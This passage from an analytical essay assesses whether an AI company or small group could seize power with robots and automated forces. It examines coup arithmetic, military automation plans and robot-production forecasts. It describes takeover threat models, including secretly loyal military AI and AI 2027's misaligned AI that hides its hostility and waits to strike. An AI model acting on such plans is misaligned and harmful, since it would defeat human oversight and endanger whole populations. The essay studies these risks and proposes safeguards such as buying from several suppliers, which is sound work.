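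Myanmar is an intermediate case. The generals who took power in February 2021 faced mass strikes and then an armed uprising that drove the army out of large areas. The army's own arms factories helped it keep fighting and made it less dependent on foreign suppliers, but the factories need imported parts, and most of its aircraft come from Russia and China.

In most of these cases the new rulers did not need private factories because they had inherited a state that could tax and pay people. Their success depended mainly on whether enough people kept working. Forethought argues that AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing the workers who stop. That would take many more machines than seizing a capital. American utilities and railways employ roughly 750,000 people. If each robot could do the work of four of them, as Binder assumes for robots that hardly ever stop,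 replacing them all would take almost 190,000 robots, about three and a half times the world's likely humanoid output for 2026. Today's humanoid robots could not do most of those jobs.

The timing matters more than the number of robots, because the group would need mass production just when it had seized a government and stopped being a private actor. It would then have a state's powers to requisition factories, ration steel and issue its own permits, the powers the United States used to move two-thirds of its car makers' tools to war work in under five months. But it could not count on the same speed, because managers and workers in 1942 wanted their country to win, while a regime facing a general strike would need the people refusing to work to build its robots. A foreign government could also stop the supply of parts, and China makes most of the magnets and nearly all of the humanoid robots.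 A group that had stockpiled robots before seizing power would be in a stronger position, but it would have had to build them as a private actor, with the delays and visibility that involves.

The third position therefore seems closest to the evidence if it is taken to mean that new rulers need reliable production, whoever owns it. Coup-makers have usually secured that production by keeping the existing workforce, which a small group that most people opposed might be unable to do.

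### How much depends on soldiers' consent

In the example of ten units, a coup by the command route needs six. Suppose machines replace the soldiers in some units and carry out any order the plotters give. With four automated units, the plotters still need two human commanders to join, and the coup can fail because each waits for the others. With five, a single human commander can decide the result. With six, the human commanders can't change it. The plotters therefore don't need complete automation, and an army could automate enough units in the capital while most of its forces elsewhere were still human.

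Automation could also protect a government. If five of the ten units were machines that reliably refused unlawful orders, no coup could gather the six it needed. This protection depends on whose instructions the machines follow when a leader's orders conflict with the law. Forethought worries that armies will leave this unclear if they automate in a hurry. A military system that was secretly loyal to an outsider, or that an intruder had compromised, could also be used in a coup, with less warning.

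As far as public information shows, no army had come near these thresholds by late 2026. Ukraine and Russia use more drones than anyone else, and some can steer themselves towards a target in the last part of their flight, but people choose most of the targets and fly most of the drones. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers without infantry. Any of the people controlling those machines from a distance could have refused.

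On 30 September 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army also intends to speed up work on autonomous artillery and other long-range fire, combat vehicles, reconnaissance and resupply boats, and to field them by its 2028 financial year, which ends in September 2028. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines in an internal memo, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

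The command is still a concept. The president can create it, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. These steps give Congress a chance to ask who could give orders to the machines. A separate Senate proposal would create a similar command with more limited powers over buying equipment.

It is harder to say how much autonomy American forces already have. Officials and experts disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. One person may count only machines that choose their own targets, while another includes a drone that follows a route by itself. A more useful measure of coup risk would be the share of a force that could act if its human operators refused, but no government publishes that figure.

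The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not ask about coups. But monitoring after deployment is also how officials would notice that a system had begun taking orders from the wrong person.

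For now, commanding a state's automated forces is mostly not an option for an AI company's leaders, but it could become one about as quickly as they could build a private force. The Army's target is less than two years away. The estimated time to reach production of 100,000 humanoid robots a year was 11 to 22 months in a converted plant and at least 29 months in a new one. Military programmes often run late, and the first autonomous units will probably be few and far from Washington. But a government that automated its military quickly could give its suppliers more coercive power than they could build for themselves, through machines that were already armed, deployed and legal.

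Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. In the ten-unit example, a supplier whose software ran only two units would still need four of the eight human commanders to join a coup. The US Air Force took a step in this direction by choosing a different company, Shield AI, to provide mission software for Anduril's Fury. But such rules need people to check compliance, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

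## What scenarios and forecasts expect

The US Army hopes to field autonomous vehicles and artillery by 2028. In the best-known AI scenario, car factories are making robots by the hundred thousand that same year. These scenarios and forecasts are expert judgement. A forecast gives a date or quantity that people can later compare with what happened. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, which makes it easier to see what each step depends on, but every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely.

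Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* with three colleagues and published it in April 2025. They describe its story as close to the single most likely path, though their own median dates for AGI were somewhat later. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that correctly anticipated chatbots and American export controls on chips. Those predictions were about software and policy, so they are weaker evidence that he can make accurate forecasts about factories.

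### The robot build-out in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over the company's AI research during 2027. It has two endings, depending on whether a joint committee of company and government officials slows the work down. In both, robots begin to matter only in 2028.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China announce special economic zones in February 2028, where builders can skip red tape. AI designs new robots at superhuman speed, so the delay comes from buying and assembling equipment. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories. American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The zones are running by May, and the Pentagon gets first priority. Kokotajlo and Lifland project a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting vehicles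 and assembly-line equipment. In the race ending, robot output reaches a million a month by the end of 2028.

One robot for each car is a reasonable guess based on floor space, since Denain and Rivière expect a similar density for both. Parts are a bigger problem, because if the 100,000 robots a month were all humanoids of today's simpler kind, they would need 7.2 million planetary reducers a year, and the world makes about three million. Superintelligent designers might find a way around the shortage, but the scenario does not explain how.

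The timetable is also much faster than any on record. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that factories convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War, because AI tracks every supplier and tells each worker what to install. Wartime car-engine plants took about 23 months to reach full output, so at that speed they would have taken under five. Tesla needed five and a half months at Fremont just to make its first robots. The scenario also assumes that Tesla and others have built large robot fleets by 2027, but Tesla started its Fremont line only in October 2026.

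*AI 2027* forecasts that once the zones are running, their economy will double in about a year, or faster while it can trade with the ordinary economy. One argument for this is that Tesla's Shanghai plant, which probably weighs well under a million tons, makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the plant buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other firms, and a ton of cars is easier to make than a ton of precision machinery.

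### The part played by government

The company takes no physical step alone in either ending. Governments create the zones and waive the rules. In the slowdown ending, the President also uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies, and most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain.

Buying the car factories is the step OpenBrain comes closest to taking without government help. It can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares, worth less than $100 billion, and the owners are eager to join because they expect huge profits. But Kokotajlo and Lifland still list government backing among the reasons the purchases go smoothly.

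Some company leaders and officials in the story fantasise about seizing power by planting secret loyalties in the AI, a plan that needs no factories. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them.

In the race ending, the AI has secretly turned against its makers, and it too decides against an open coup in late 2027, because people could still shut it down, lead in physical capabilities and control nuclear weapons. It attacks only in mid-2030, after two and a half years of building. The story is fiction, but it reflects a forecast of extremely fast AI progress, and physical assets are still a reason for the AI to wait.

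### What the scenario's authors have said since

In September 2025 Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI would learn to control robots very quickly and that producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. He thought a very wealthy company would "probably buy up a bunch of car factories or partner with car factories". At first it would also pay millions of people to build things, with AI coaching unskilled workers by phone. In his account the workers come to special economic zones, which the company would need a government to create.

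By then his median date for AGI was 2029, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress. In early 2026 he and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It was too early to grade the predictions about factories. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its original speed, OpenBrain would start buying car plants in about August 2029 instead of February 2028.

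Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, also called *Plan A*, in the summer of 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it starts from a timeline similar to *AI 2027*'s. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The two governments also negotiate "severe limits on AI progress and robot production", according to a footnote. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. To enforce a limit on robots, officials would have to find the factories and then count their output, which is harder. One reader commented that a government worried enough to make such a deal would probably use existing legal powers to take over the AI companies. If so, a private build-out might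 never get far.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Denain and Rivière's projection does not depend on superintelligence. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited, while ordinary people still run the factories. They expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, so output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000.

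Applying the growth rates of past demand shocks gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière get lower figures when they work from factories and parts, because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants and have only about two years of full production. The table gives these lower estimates for yearly world output at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual success |
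|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million or more |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates depend heavily on the supply of reducers. Reducer makers' current expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a 10- to 30-fold expansion would support 5 to 15 million. Producing ten million a year would also require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and some 40,000 construction workers.

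These are world totals. A group that made a tenth of the humanoids in the "clearly achievable" range would be making 150,000 to 300,000 a year three years after demand took off. Drone production could increase within the first year, so drones are the more pressing concern if the worry is the use of force.

*AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month within a year of the surge, a figure that includes machines other than humanoids. Most of the difference comes from superintelligent management and robots that help build robots, both of which Denain and Rivière leave out. They also published forecasting questions on robotics with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Because those questions will eventually have answers, they are a better test of forecasters than a scenario.

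### Forecasters who expect decades

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* divides sceptics' doubts into limits on AI progress, such as the supply of chips, and limits on automation, such as factory build times and regulation. The reply to the first is that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently. That reply does not address the limits on factories, which are much of the case for slower change.

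Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of that case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and the last depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign whole plants around them. The argument applies less to a group that makes robots for its own use, which has no customers to win over but would still have to redesign its plant.

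In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who covers AI and robotics. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

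Lee's main evidence is how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw a company's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university, and they worked well enough that he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks humanoids lack the touch and fine control of a human hand and break down too often. He argues that a robot is not worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

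Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, is the best-known sceptic about robot hands. As the debate's moderator summarised his view, engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they cannot train robots on that data. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar to cameras.

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If she is right, existing robots could become useful quickly, as Physical Intelligence's work with simple grippers suggests. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit the robots.

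A private group would need much less than self-sufficiency, because it could buy materials and hire people. Lee expects that AI could direct a society of human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them cost-effectively, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people and doubts they would accept it. So even on his long timeline, a group could gain economic power soon and still depend on human consent.

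Some forecasts are slower than they sound. Bank of America projects three billion humanoids by 2060, about two billion of them in homes (Fortune, 2026). Reaching that number from the few tens of thousands that existed at the end of 2025 takes about 17 doublings in 35 years, or one every two years, while yearly output has recently doubled in six or seven months. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, household robots reach the stage Waymo's driverless taxis were at in 2025 only between 2028 and 2030. Those taxis worked well but served only a few cities.

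### Robot makers' targets and results

American robot makers have mostly missed their own targets. In April 2024 Musk thought Tesla might sell Optimus to other companies by the end of 2025, but Tesla now expects to do so after the end of 2027. In January 2025 he said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year and that he was confident of several thousand. By one count, makers outside China shipped only about 3,600 humanoids in total in 2025, so Tesla probably did not build several thousand, unless analysts missed robots that it kept for itself.

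Agility said in 2023 that its RoboFab factory could reach 10,000 robots a year, but output is still far below that. China's AgiBot reportedly aimed for up to 5,000 robots in 2025 and shipped slightly more.

These results are a reason to expect American companies to run a year or two behind their announced dates. They are weaker evidence of how fast production could grow if demand surged, because a company without buyers has little reason to run its factory at full capacity.

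### The assumptions that divide fast and slow forecasters

| Assumption | Faster forecasts | Slower forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot skill | AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot (Binder), and software is the main thing missing (Cotra) | Hands, durability and repair will take many more years (Lee, Brooks) |
| Factory time | Conversion about five times faster than in wartime (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 6 to 10 months for a retrofit, and two years or more for a new Western plant (Denain and Rivière) |
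| Demand | Almost unlimited once robots can do most manual work (Denain and Rivière's scenario) | Firms prefer cheaper specialised robots with a few people beside them (Lee) |
| Permission | Governments waive rules to win a race (*AI 2027*) | Approval and institutional change take years (Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor) |

Robot skill accounts for most of the gap, because people disagree about it by decades and about factory time by only months or a couple of years. Cotra and Lee would both change their minds about skill based on how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would also watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

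A group that would use the robots itself depends less on demand, provided it can pay for them, and more on government permission. In the fast scenario, the government gives permission because the United States is racing China and it wants the company to succeed. A company that its own government distrusted would get no special zone and would have to convert its car plants under the same rules as everyone else.
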